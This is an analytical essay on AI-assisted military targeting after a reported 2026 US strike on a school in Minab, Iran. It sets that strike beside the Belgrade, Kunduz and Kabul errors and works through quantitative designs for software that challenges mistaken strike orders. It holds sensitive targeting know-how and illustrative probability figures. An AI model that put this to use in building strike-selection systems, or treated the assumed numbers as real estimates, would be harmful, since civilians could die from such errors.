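Before a campaign, planners generate target lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with AI tools such as Claude. The same official said planners can adjust a list to favour, for example, nearby targets or those that a weapon is likely to destroy. They could just as easily put the targets with the oldest evidence at the top for review.

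Albergotti describes a last check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when reviewers look over the targets to confirm that they are legitimate. If something seems odd, they send it for analysis by computer-vision software that can compare satellite images taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. The software could reveal a new wall, but it runs only after a reviewer becomes suspicious, and a reviewer with an outdated file has little reason to be. Running the comparison on every planned target would remove the dependence on a reviewer's suspicion.

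It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. If Central Command did request vetting, the process missed the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

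### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, roughly three times the daily average for the first 38 days of the campaign. The order for such a large assault came in the last days of February, and staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. According to Erfan, Maven helped them build and vet proposed target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours.

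If comparing old and new images of one site took an analyst 15 minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours. Twelve analysts working eight-hour days could finish in under three days, but three analysts working a single night would get through fewer than 100 sites. Software can speed up the comparison, but someone still has to review what it flags.

Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon had dismantled most of its civilian-harm units, whose staff were the people most likely to look for a school. On the orders of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it had cut those staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. The team at Central Command, which covers Iran, went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reported that the administration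 also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but needed Congress to change the law that requires it.

Even the full team might not have saved the school, because ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a few days. But someone assigned to look for civilians near a target is more likely to notice a playground than someone assigned to confirm a naval base, and the team could have prioritized sites close to homes and public buildings.

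### Warnings that commanders bypassed, and one that never came

In July 2026, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, as Cohen recounts in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The commanders approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for “expediency”, in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the mistake. The New Arab's article on the same CNN report, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted staff to verify the old intelligence again.

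In September, Bloomberg's sources said some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it didn't. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had included the school site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Relying on Maven to flag bad intelligence and trusting its recommendations too much are both forms of automation bias.

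Both accounts can be true if they concern different systems. The database may have marked the entry as old while Maven imported only the coordinates and the label. Staff using Maven would then have seen an ordinary target, even though commanders had received a warning by another route. The analyst's 2019 note failed to get through in much the same way, because it stayed in the tool where the analyst had typed it.

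However, the two systems may not have been separate. The former official quoted by Reader Supported News said that intelligence agencies build their target databases in Maven itself, so the “target-development platform” in CNN's account could be Maven or a part of it. A Palantir product sheet also advertises a target-management tool, Target Workbench, with alerts about “the decay time of intelligence” and connections to no-strike lists, but Central Command may not have had those alerts switched on. If it did, either CNN's and Bloomberg's sources were describing different kinds of warning or one group is wrong.

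A targeting aid could plausibly warn about an entry's age or about its content. An age alert needs only a date and reads the same for every old entry. A content alert would have shown staff that this building had a playground and its own entrance. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets had gone five years without a review. The age alert on the school would have been one of 600 identical alerts, and a commander who cleared them all together would have learned nothing about Minab. Staff waiting for Maven to flag a specific problem could truthfully say that it never did.

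Rank could also explain the difference. Once a senior commander has waived a warning, subordinates may see only that the target is approved and reasonably assume that somebody has resolved any doubts. An aid can prevent this by keeping the waived warning on the target's file, along with who waived it and why.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that the intelligence was old and chose not to wait, so another alert about its age would probably have changed nothing. But nothing in these accounts suggests they knew that the building was a school, so their order was still mistaken, and an image of the playground might have stopped them. If Maven's users never saw any warning, the remedy is to show the database's alerts on the screen where people choose targets. The systems' logs should show whether the school's entry had an alert, who saw it and who cleared it. Until someone publishes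 them, both versions depend on anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or their superiors.

Sources also disagree about AI's part in the strike. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over many years and said that AI would probably not have made this error. Bloomberg's sources partly blamed the staff's reliance on Maven. Both accounts can be true if people entered the school in the database with the wrong label and Maven later recommended it to a planner as a target without checking it. Hardly anyone had time to question the label that day.

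### What the military changed in Maven

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. On this view, checking the intelligence was the military's job, but some military staff thought Maven was doing it. People need to know which checks an aid runs before they rely on it, and the aid should display unchecked targets differently from those that have passed.

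Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for updating information on planned targets before it authorises a strike. At Minab, such a check could have found evidence of civilian use, including the business listing, the separate entrance and the football pitch.

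The new version still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a supposed barracks as a school and the commander drops the target, the false entry stays in the database until someone updates it. A month later, a planner using another program could put the school back on a target list. The changes should make errors easier to detect, but corrections may still not reach other planners, and a commander in a hurry may not read the warning.

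The published accounts give no figures for how many bad targets the new checks catch or how many sound ones they flag. Palantir has a commercial interest in promoting the checks. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company as focusing on civilian protection in anticipation of a divided Washington.

### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

The Pentagon gave the Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April 2026. Central Command then kept the report, and a US official told CNN that it needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).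 On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

Central Command also withheld many of its findings from its own officers. Cohen's sources said it had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, even though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information to avoid a similar error. By early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The sources said this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike. The US official said nothing was missing because the independent inquiry was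 supposed to replace that stage.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that July that the officers who proposed the target had the procurement agency's street address but no map that showed its building. They estimated the building's position from the numbering of nearby streets and arrived at the embassy's location instead.

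China had moved its embassy to that site in 1996, but none of the databases the military used to validate targets had the new location. Checking the target against the no-strike list would have found no match. Tenet acknowledged that nobody in the review process had caught the poor method or noticed that the embassy was missing from the databases. Reviewers at several headquarters had checked the target, but they relied on the same incomplete databases, so their agreement added very little. American diplomats had visited the new embassy and could have corrected the record.

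One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the agency's headquarters. The officer raised this with colleagues and contacted staff at the task force in Naples, but the doubt stayed among working-level staff. The formal review did not detect the error, and the strike went ahead. A telephone call leaves nothing on the target's file for the next reviewer. If the officer had been able to attach the doubt to that file, everyone who later approved the strike would have had it in front of them.

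### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that at least 42 people died. The crew had meant to attack a building about 400 metres away that Taliban fighters had seized.

General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the military's findings that November. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and a fault then cut off the aircraft's electronic messages and video link. The crew had the right coordinates, but the aircraft had left its usual orbit, and its sensors pointed to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had received, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its orbit, the coordinates led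 the sensors to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description and kept the hospital as their target.

About a minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram airfield that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match. This was an unusually simple failure of detection, because a program can compare coordinates with thousands of protected sites in less than a second, which would have left most of the minute to radio the aircraft. The program could also have shown that the building was hundreds of metres from the target in the original request. However, the crew gave the coordinates by radio, so somebody would have had to type them in before software could check them.

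Officers did not act on the later warnings in time. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m., and Médecins Sans Frontières reached an American officer at Bagram by telephone at 2:20. The headquarters did not understand its mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing. The caller had correctly identified the hospital, but the officers still had to connect that report with their gunship. An aid that had the aircraft's target and the hospital's position on one map could have made that connection immediately.

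### The drone strike in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, near the end of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike on a white Toyota in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, as Crootof recounts. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack. Its operators followed the car for about eight hours, believing the driver was preparing one. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

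The intelligence was only hours old, and much of it was live video, but the operators misinterpreted it. Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and once the operators had settled on Ahmadi's, his ordinary errands looked suspicious to them. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A check on the age of the evidence would have found nothing wrong, and there was no reason for an aid worker's car to be on a no-strike list.

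Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child would have been easy to miss at the time. The main problem was a failure to detect the error, because the people assessing the car shared the same assumption. Said recommended what the military calls red-teaming, in which a team works alongside the people planning a strike to challenge their assumptions.

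Software could do part of that job. In Kabul it could have raised the possibility, at each stop, that an innocent driver might have done the same thing, and it could have searched every frame of the video for children. But if its developers had trained it on the same analysts' judgements, it might have classified the car as suspicious too.

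## How an aid can tell that an order is probably mistaken

A targeting aid can only look for warning signs that are more common in mistaken orders than in correct ones, because detecting a mistake directly would require the facts that are in doubt. It can run six such checks, and each misses some errors that another would catch.

### The age of the evidence

The simplest check catches stale intelligence by comparing today's date with the date of the newest evidence about a site. If sites of a certain type change use at a steady rate r per year, the chance that one of them has changed after t years is 1 − exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. The Minab images were reportedly seven years old. At an illustrative rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of a change in that time is 1 − exp(−0.07), or about 6.8 per cent.

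The rate matters as much as the age, as these illustrative figures show.

| Target | Rate of change | Age of evidence | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground bunker | 0.1% a year | 7 years | 0.7% |
| Office or barracks | 1% a year | 7 years | 6.8% |
| Building in a fast-growing district | 5% a year | 7 years | 30% |
| Parked vehicle | 5% an hour | 24 hours | 70% |

Vehicles are a special problem because staff plan many strikes well ahead. In the US Army War College paper *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff put the usual lead time at 24 to 96 hours and say that a mobile target has probably moved by then.

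Like any age alert, the formula treats every seven-year-old barracks alike. It also overstates the chance of a mistaken order, because a barracks that has become an ammunition depot is still a lawful target. The rate is unlikely to stay constant in wartime, when families flee, armies move their headquarters and clinics open in whatever buildings are left.

An aid that checks the age of its evidence can also count from the wrong date. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to the US defence secretary that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after an analyst raised concerns in 2019 (Kaine 2026). If each revalidation resets the date on the file, old evidence will look fresh. The aid should count from the day a person or sensor last observed the site.

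### Visible change at the site

Comparing an old image with a new one can reveal walls, gates and playgrounds that the file does not mention. At Minab, builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2022 more walls went up, separating what is now a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

Such a comparison can find only changes made after the older image was taken. If the Minab file held images from 2019, comparing them with one from 2026 would have shown that the clinic's walls were new, but it would not have flagged the school's entrances, which appear in both. To catch the school, the software would have had to use the image from which analysts first classified the building as military.

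A building can also change use without looking different from above. The CIA's director told Congress that satellite images of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed no flags, seals or clear markings (Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). The opposite error, taking a visible change as proof that civilians have moved in, is common too. Armies also build walls and repair roofs, so such a change is only a reason to look at the site again.

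### No-strike lists and public maps

If the chosen point matches an accurate entry on a no-strike list, the order very likely needs correcting. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the order is sound. Tenet said the agencies built their databases to catalogue targets and gave foreign embassies little attention because they were not targets. One result was that the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its old location, about four miles from the real building.

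Public sources can fill some of these gaps. The Minab school had its own website, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Giga Maps, a project of UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union, already marks more than 2.2 million schools in 140 countries, according to Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *Signal from Space*.

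Maps go out of date as well. Some maps published after the embassy moved in 1996, including some from the Yugoslav government, still showed it in the wrong place. In USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, an official says that the 1997 American map showed an unidentified building at the embassy's actual location. An aid should treat an unlabelled building as missing information and try to identify it. It should also be cautious with maps that anyone can edit, since an enemy could add a false school to protect a missile store.

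A targeting aid needs the outlines of individual buildings, because an intended target can be close to a school. The Minab school was less than 100 yards from the naval base, so an aid that challenged every strike within 100 yards of a school would have challenged strikes on parts of the base.

### Known friendly positions

To avoid firing on friendly units, an aid can compare the target's location with their reported positions. The US Army's artillery software, AFATDS, already checks whether a fire mission breaks the boundaries and restrictions planners have drawn to protect troops, civilians and religious sites. Lowrance and colleagues report that leaders still usually confirm with airspace managers and others in the fires cell, probably because they doubt that the software's information is current. The researchers propose giving it live air and ground positions and a three-dimensional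 map.

A vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 830 metres a minute, so a position report that is five minutes old can be wrong by more than four kilometres. An aid could allow for this by drawing a circle around each unit's last reported position and widening it until the next report arrives. As the circles grow, however, the targets of more correct orders fall inside them, and the aid raises more false challenges.

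Units that are not reporting do not appear on the map. The Gettysburg had this problem when its data link failed, and an aid using the same link would have found no conflict with the order to fire. An aid should therefore show the operator both whether it has found a friendly unit and whether the link is working.

### What the operator says and what the sensors show

When an operator describes the target, the aid can compare that description with the sensor data. This check would have suited the Vincennes incident, in which the crew reported that the aircraft was descending while the ship's computers recorded it climbing. It is the only one of the six checks that uses the operator's understanding of the target, which is the source of the mistake.

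An aid needs a description of the intended target to compare with its sensor data, and coordinates alone give it very little. It could ask the operator to enter a few words, such as "barracks, two storeys, no civilians". The operator has to supply these words, because if the software takes them from the target's folder, the aid will only compare the folder with the sensor data and will miss the operator's misunderstanding.

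Sometimes the sensors are wrong and the operator is right. The Patriot system that classified a Tornado as a missile would have contradicted a crew who correctly called it a friendly jet. An operator may also have information that no sensor recorded, such as a radio call from a patrol that just walked past the building. A mismatch shows that either the operator or the sensors are probably wrong, and the aid should present it that way rather than as the operator's error.

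### Disagreement between sources

Comparing records can catch any kind of error, even one that none of the newest images show, because two records that contradict each other cannot both be right. In the Belgrade case, a 1997 report gave the embassy's correct address. The address was incidental to the report's subject, and nobody entered it in the database. Software that searched every report for addresses near the target could have found it.

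Most contradictions are trivial, however. One analyst rounds the coordinates, another spells the street name differently, and a third uses an army unit's old name. An aid that reported all of these would make the important ones hard to notice. It could prioritize contradictions that would change the decision, such as a disagreement over whether a building is an embassy or an office.

### A thousand orders, five of them mistaken

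Even an aid with good checks will mostly challenge correct orders if mistakes are rare. Suppose operators give 1,000 orders and five are mistaken. The aid catches 80 per cent of the mistaken orders and wrongly challenges 5 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore challenges four mistaken orders and about 50 correct ones.

| | Challenged | Not challenged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken orders | 4 | 1 | 5 |
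| Correct orders | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| Total | about 54 | about 946 | 1,000 |

Only four of the 54 challenges are right, or 7.4 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It divides the chance that an order is both mistaken and challenged by the chance that an order is challenged at all:

(0.80 × 0.005) ÷ (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) = 0.074

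About 12 in 13 of these challenges are false, which can lead to alarm fatigue, where operators pay less attention to warnings after many false ones. But a challenged order still has a 7.4 per cent chance of being mistaken, roughly fifteen times the 0.5 per cent chance for all orders. For an unchallenged order, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, though one mistaken order still goes through.

Reducing false challenges improves these figures much more than catching the last mistake. If the aid caught all five mistaken orders, 9 per cent of its challenges would be right. If it still caught four but wrongly challenged only 1 per cent of correct orders, 29 per cent would be right. The result also depends on how careful the operators are. If 50 orders in 1,000 were mistaken, perhaps because staff had rushed the target list, 46 per cent of the original aid's challenges would be right.

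Without better evidence, a more sensitive aid will usually catch more mistaken orders but also challenge more correct ones. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes the same trade-off in software that proposes people as targets. In one of its hypothetical examples, a system that selects only people who show every feature on its list is wrong about one person in 100 but misses half of the real targets. Relaxing the rule finds more real targets but also selects more civilians.

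### Why a second check may add nothing

A second check could provide better evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first and ran on the 54 challenged orders, it would on average flag 3.2 of the four mistaken orders and 2.5 of the 50 correct ones. An order that failed both checks would then have a 56 per cent chance of being mistaken, up from 7.4 per cent after the first check.

This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that when one gets an order wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. If both use the same database and the same rule, the second will flag the same 54 orders, and the chance will stay at 7.4 per cent. It will also miss the same mistaken order, just as a checker that uses the operator's own database repeats the operator's errors.

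The Belgrade reviewers, who shared incomplete databases, failed in this way. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in the database, which Tenet called a "circular process". The package contained no warning about the location, so they assumed the location was accurate.

If three reviewers each missed 20 per cent of errors independently, all three would miss the same error less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all relied on one faulty database, they could all miss the same 20 per cent, and their three signatures would look just as reassuring.

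An aid can guard against this by recording where each fact came from and counting origins instead of documents. If ten reports all repeat one assessment from 2012, the aid should show them as one source. It should also record the method used to obtain each fact. If the Belgrade file had named the land-navigation technique used to estimate the building's position, software could have warned every later reviewer that the building might be somewhere else.

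Wolf writes that a person can check software's proposals by looking at the same data again and asking whether the result seems right, or by checking a feature the software did not use. Checking a new feature is more likely to reveal an error, but only an error that affects that feature. Wolf's example comes from +972 Magazine's account of Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. According to that account, whose accuracy is disputed, operators checked only that the person was male. That check would have caught women listed by mistake, but not civilian men.

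A single feature can outweigh a great deal of other evidence. In another of Wolf's hypothetical cases, nine features make it 90 per cent likely that a person is a target, and one contrary feature cuts that to 0.1 per cent. Similarly, if nine reports call a building a barracks, a tenth adds little, but one clear picture of children at the gate could outweigh them all. An aid should therefore search specifically for signs of civilian or friendly use, because an ordinary target folder mostly contains evidence of military use.

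### When the stated probability is wrong

Many recognition programs attach a probability to each result. These probabilities are useful only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies. For example, if an aid gives each of 100 orders a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken, about ten of them should be mistaken.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force targeting program that badly overestimated its own accuracy. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but gave its own confidence as 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

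This can happen partly because of how these programs calculate confidence. The last step in many neural networks is a function called softmax, which rescales the network's outputs so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they all add up to 1. The results look like probabilities, but the rescaling does not make them match how often the network is right. If a network has been trained to recognise only tanks, trucks and launchers, softmax will divide 100 per cent among those three even when the picture shows a school bus.

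Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that would send low-confidence detections to an analyst and could pass high-confidence ones straight to the next stage, depending on how much risk the commander accepted. A person would still authorise each strike. The design would save time if the confidence scores were well calibrated. With scores like those of the Air Force program, many wrong detections would skip the analyst.

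Developers can correct the scores by testing the program on examples with known answers. If results marked 90 per cent are right only 25 per cent of the time, the program can show 25 per cent instead. The correction holds only in conditions like those of the test, so a new sensor angle or snowfall can make the scores wrong again. Checking the scores is also slow because mistaken orders are rare. In the 1,000-order example, chance alone could easily change the number of correct challenges from four to as few as one or as many as eight, so developers would need many more orders to confirm the 7.4 per cent figure.

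Good calibration is not enough either. An aid that gave each of the 1,000 orders a 0.5 per cent chance of being mistaken would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would never single out the five mistaken ones.

### What recognition software can do now

The best recent figures for finding schools come from a civilian project to connect them to the internet. Elmimouni and colleagues took a detector trained on satellite images of American schools and ran it unchanged on images of Lesotho. It found 47 per cent of the schools in the test images, and 30 per cent of its detections were correct. After further training on 200 local images, it found 95 per cent of the schools, and 84 per cent of its detections were correct. A model trained on the Lesotho images without the American ones did almost as well, scoring 88 per cent on both measures.

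Brief local training can therefore turn a poor school detector into a good one. But someone has to collect and label the images beforehand, which may be difficult in a country where a war has just begun. The 84 per cent also depends on the test images, which included many schools. On a list of 1,000 military targets that included only a few schools, a much larger share of the detections would be false, for the same reason that most challenges are false in the 1,000-order example.

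*Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (2024) uses settings that favour finding every school, even if this produces more false detections, because people can remove a false detection later more easily than they can add a missed school. Avoiding missed schools matters even more for a targeting aid, but its false detections interrupt people who may be under pressure.

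Camouflage makes military vehicles harder to recognise. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. It did much worse on real pictures of camouflaged ones. Using image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training pictures raised the detector's score by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 for those under netting, on a 100-point scale that rewards both finding a vehicle and naming its type. The best method gained only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage.

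These were mostly close-up pictures taken from the ground, with the vehicles still plainly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The camouflage test included the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90. An aid that confuses those two tanks could fail to challenge an order to fire on a friendly tank, or could challenge a correct order to fire on an enemy.

Bad weather can also make an aid less accurate. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, on 18 types of vehicle. Snow and rain, which break up the whole picture, reduced accuracy much more than a solid object covering one part of the vehicle. Extra training on military pictures improved accuracy on clear images but could make the models less robust when something obscured the view, so a developer who tested only on clear images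 could choose a less robust model.

Livingstone's article, which Air Force Times also carried, repeats Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. In the same year, the deputy commander of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA, a defence and electronics association. These assessments predate the changes that followed the Minab strike and are not a guide to Maven's accuracy today.

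Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, argues against relying on AI to select targets at all, because it will always be prone to fail on data unlike its training data. This objection is weaker for software that only questions orders, since the delay from a mistaken challenge is less serious than the deaths that a wrongly selected target can cause. It still applies when the software misses a mistake, because automation bias may lead the operator to treat the lack of a challenge as a sign that the order is correct.

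Language models could help most with the checks that depend on text, such as finding an embassy's address in an unrelated report or a school in a business directory. The published arguments for this use rely more on expectation than on measurement. Albergotti argues that AI can take in far more information than the present system, which depends on people, but gives no error rate for this kind of search. The general who graded Maven also warned that AI models can hallucinate, producing convincing but false statements. An aid can limit that risk by showing the operator the passage it found, with its source and date. The operator can check a line from a school's website in a few seconds, but can't quickly check an unsupported statement that the building is probably a school.

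## How much doubt justifies interrupting the operator

Designers of a targeting aid need a rule for when the estimated chance of a mistaken order is high enough to interrupt the operator. That threshold should depend on how much time there is to ask. A 5 per cent chance can be enough to question an order about a building that will still be there in an hour, but if the order concerns a missile that will arrive in a minute, even a 50 per cent chance may not be.

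### Deriving the threshold

Six quantities go into the rule:

- p is the chance that the order is mistaken.
- L is the harm that a mistaken strike would do.
- q is the chance that a challenge stops a mistaken strike.
- D is the harm of losing a correct strike.
- s is the chance that a challenge causes that loss, for instance because the target moves while the operator is reading.
- c is the cost of the interruption itself, mainly the operator's time and attention.

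L, D and c need a common unit, but the choice of unit is arbitrary because only their ratios matter.

If the aid stays silent, the expected harm is pL. If it challenges the order, a mistaken strike still goes ahead with probability 1 − q, a correct strike fails to happen with probability s, and the interruption costs c either way. The expected harm is then p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)sD + c. This is smaller than pL when

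p > (sD + c) ÷ (qL + sD)

If c is greater than qL, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent. The aid should then stay silent even about a certainly mistaken order, because interrupting would do more harm than it could be expected to prevent.

As an illustrative example, a planned strike on a building might have L = 100 (the loss from a mistaken strike) and D = 20 (the loss from stopping a correct one). A query might stop half of mistaken strikes and lose one correct strike in 20, and each query adds a loss of 0.2. It is then justified when the probability that the order is mistaken exceeds (1 + 0.2) ÷ (50 + 1), or about 2.4 per cent. A hold stops more mistaken strikes but also loses more correct ones, since a second officer may be hard to find. A refusal stops every strike it applies to, if the operator has no other way to send the order.

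| Response | q | s | c | Better than silence when p exceeds | Best choice when p is | Net gain at p = 7.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.4% | 2.4% to 12.9% | 2.6 |
| Hold | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 7.3% | 12.9% to 54% | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16.7% | above 54% | −11.1 |

In the 1,000-order example, the doubt about each challenged order is 7.4 per cent, so the aid should therefore query it. A hold would be only slightly better than staying silent. It would stop more of the mistaken strikes but would also lose 30 per cent of the correct strikes it delayed.

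Now suppose the operator orders an interceptor fired at an incoming missile. Losing a correct shot could mean losing the ship, so D rises to 200. Time is short, so s rises to 0.4. With the other query values unchanged, the threshold is (80 + 0.2) ÷ (50 + 80), or about 62 per cent. It would be only 17 per cent if D alone had risen, and 14 per cent if s alone had. The captain of the Vincennes faced stakes as high as in the missile example, but he had over three minutes, so a short question was much less likely to make the ship lose its chance to fire.

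A flag needs no reply from the operator, so it can be worth showing when a query is not. If a flag stops only 20 per cent of mistaken shots, loses 1 per cent of correct ones and carries a penalty of 0.05, it is worth showing in the missile case when the chance of a mistake is above about 9 per cent. In the earlier example of a ship with a faulty IFF set, a contact that gave no reply had a 33 per cent chance of being friendly. On these numbers, that is too little doubt for a query but more than enough for a flag.

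### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before acting the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for a question by finding the best action after each possible answer, averaging the values of those actions weighted by each answer's probability, and subtracting the value of the best action without asking. Their software asks the question only if the result outweighs the burden of asking.

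In the planned strike, a correct strike counts as a gain of 20 and a mistaken one as a loss of 100. With a 7.4 per cent chance that the order is mistaken, striking at once has an expected value of 0.926 × 20 − 0.074 × 100, or 11.1. Someone who knew whether the order was mistaken would strike only when it was correct, for an expected value of 18.5. A perfect answer to the query would therefore add 7.4, which is 37 times the value lost by asking.

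Most answers are worth less, and those that cannot change the decision are worth nothing. With these values, striking is better than not striking until the doubt passes 16.7 per cent, so a further report that could raise the doubt to 12 per cent at most would not change the decision, however accurate it was.

An answer that comes too late is also useless. The q in the formula is the product of the chances that the answer arrives in time, that it reveals the error, and that the operator acts on it. If these are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, q is about 0.5. If the first falls to 10 per cent, q drops to 0.056 and the threshold for a query about the building rises from 2.4 to 18 per cent.

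Many programs use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Calculating the value of information matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence level in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed level does not account for the stakes. An aid that queried an order whenever its doubt exceeded 5 per cent would be right to interrupt the planned strike but badly wrong to interrupt the missile defence.

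Asking questions to reduce uncertainty can also waste the operator's time. An aid may be unsure whether a building is a barracks or an ammunition store, but if both are lawful targets and the same weapon suits both, the answer makes no difference. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on household tasks in which an assistant had to work out a user's preferences. An assistant that asked only when the expected benefit outweighed the burden of asking satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. One trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions.

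When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the calculation often favoured acting first. Nobody can undo a strike, so an aid that learned from office work when to ask may ask too rarely about strikes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so giving a model longer to think does not replace calculating whether to ask.

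### When to ask, and whom to keep waiting

How much an answer helps also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left a piece of information out of AI agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. In one set of tasks, agents that did not know the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 per cent of the time. Telling them the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78 per cent, but telling them 70 per cent of the way through brought no improvement. Supplying missing input data, by contrast, helped until about halfway through.

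None of the models asked at the best time when the choice was left to them. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Newer models have replaced both, but the effect of timing depended largely on the task.

Asking what a building is used for disrupts a planned strike least when somebody first nominates the building as a target. Staff can still choose another target then, so both D and s are small. An hour before launch, the same question could prevent the mission. Some facts, such as whether a vehicle is still in place, are worth checking only shortly before launch, because an earlier answer would be out of date.

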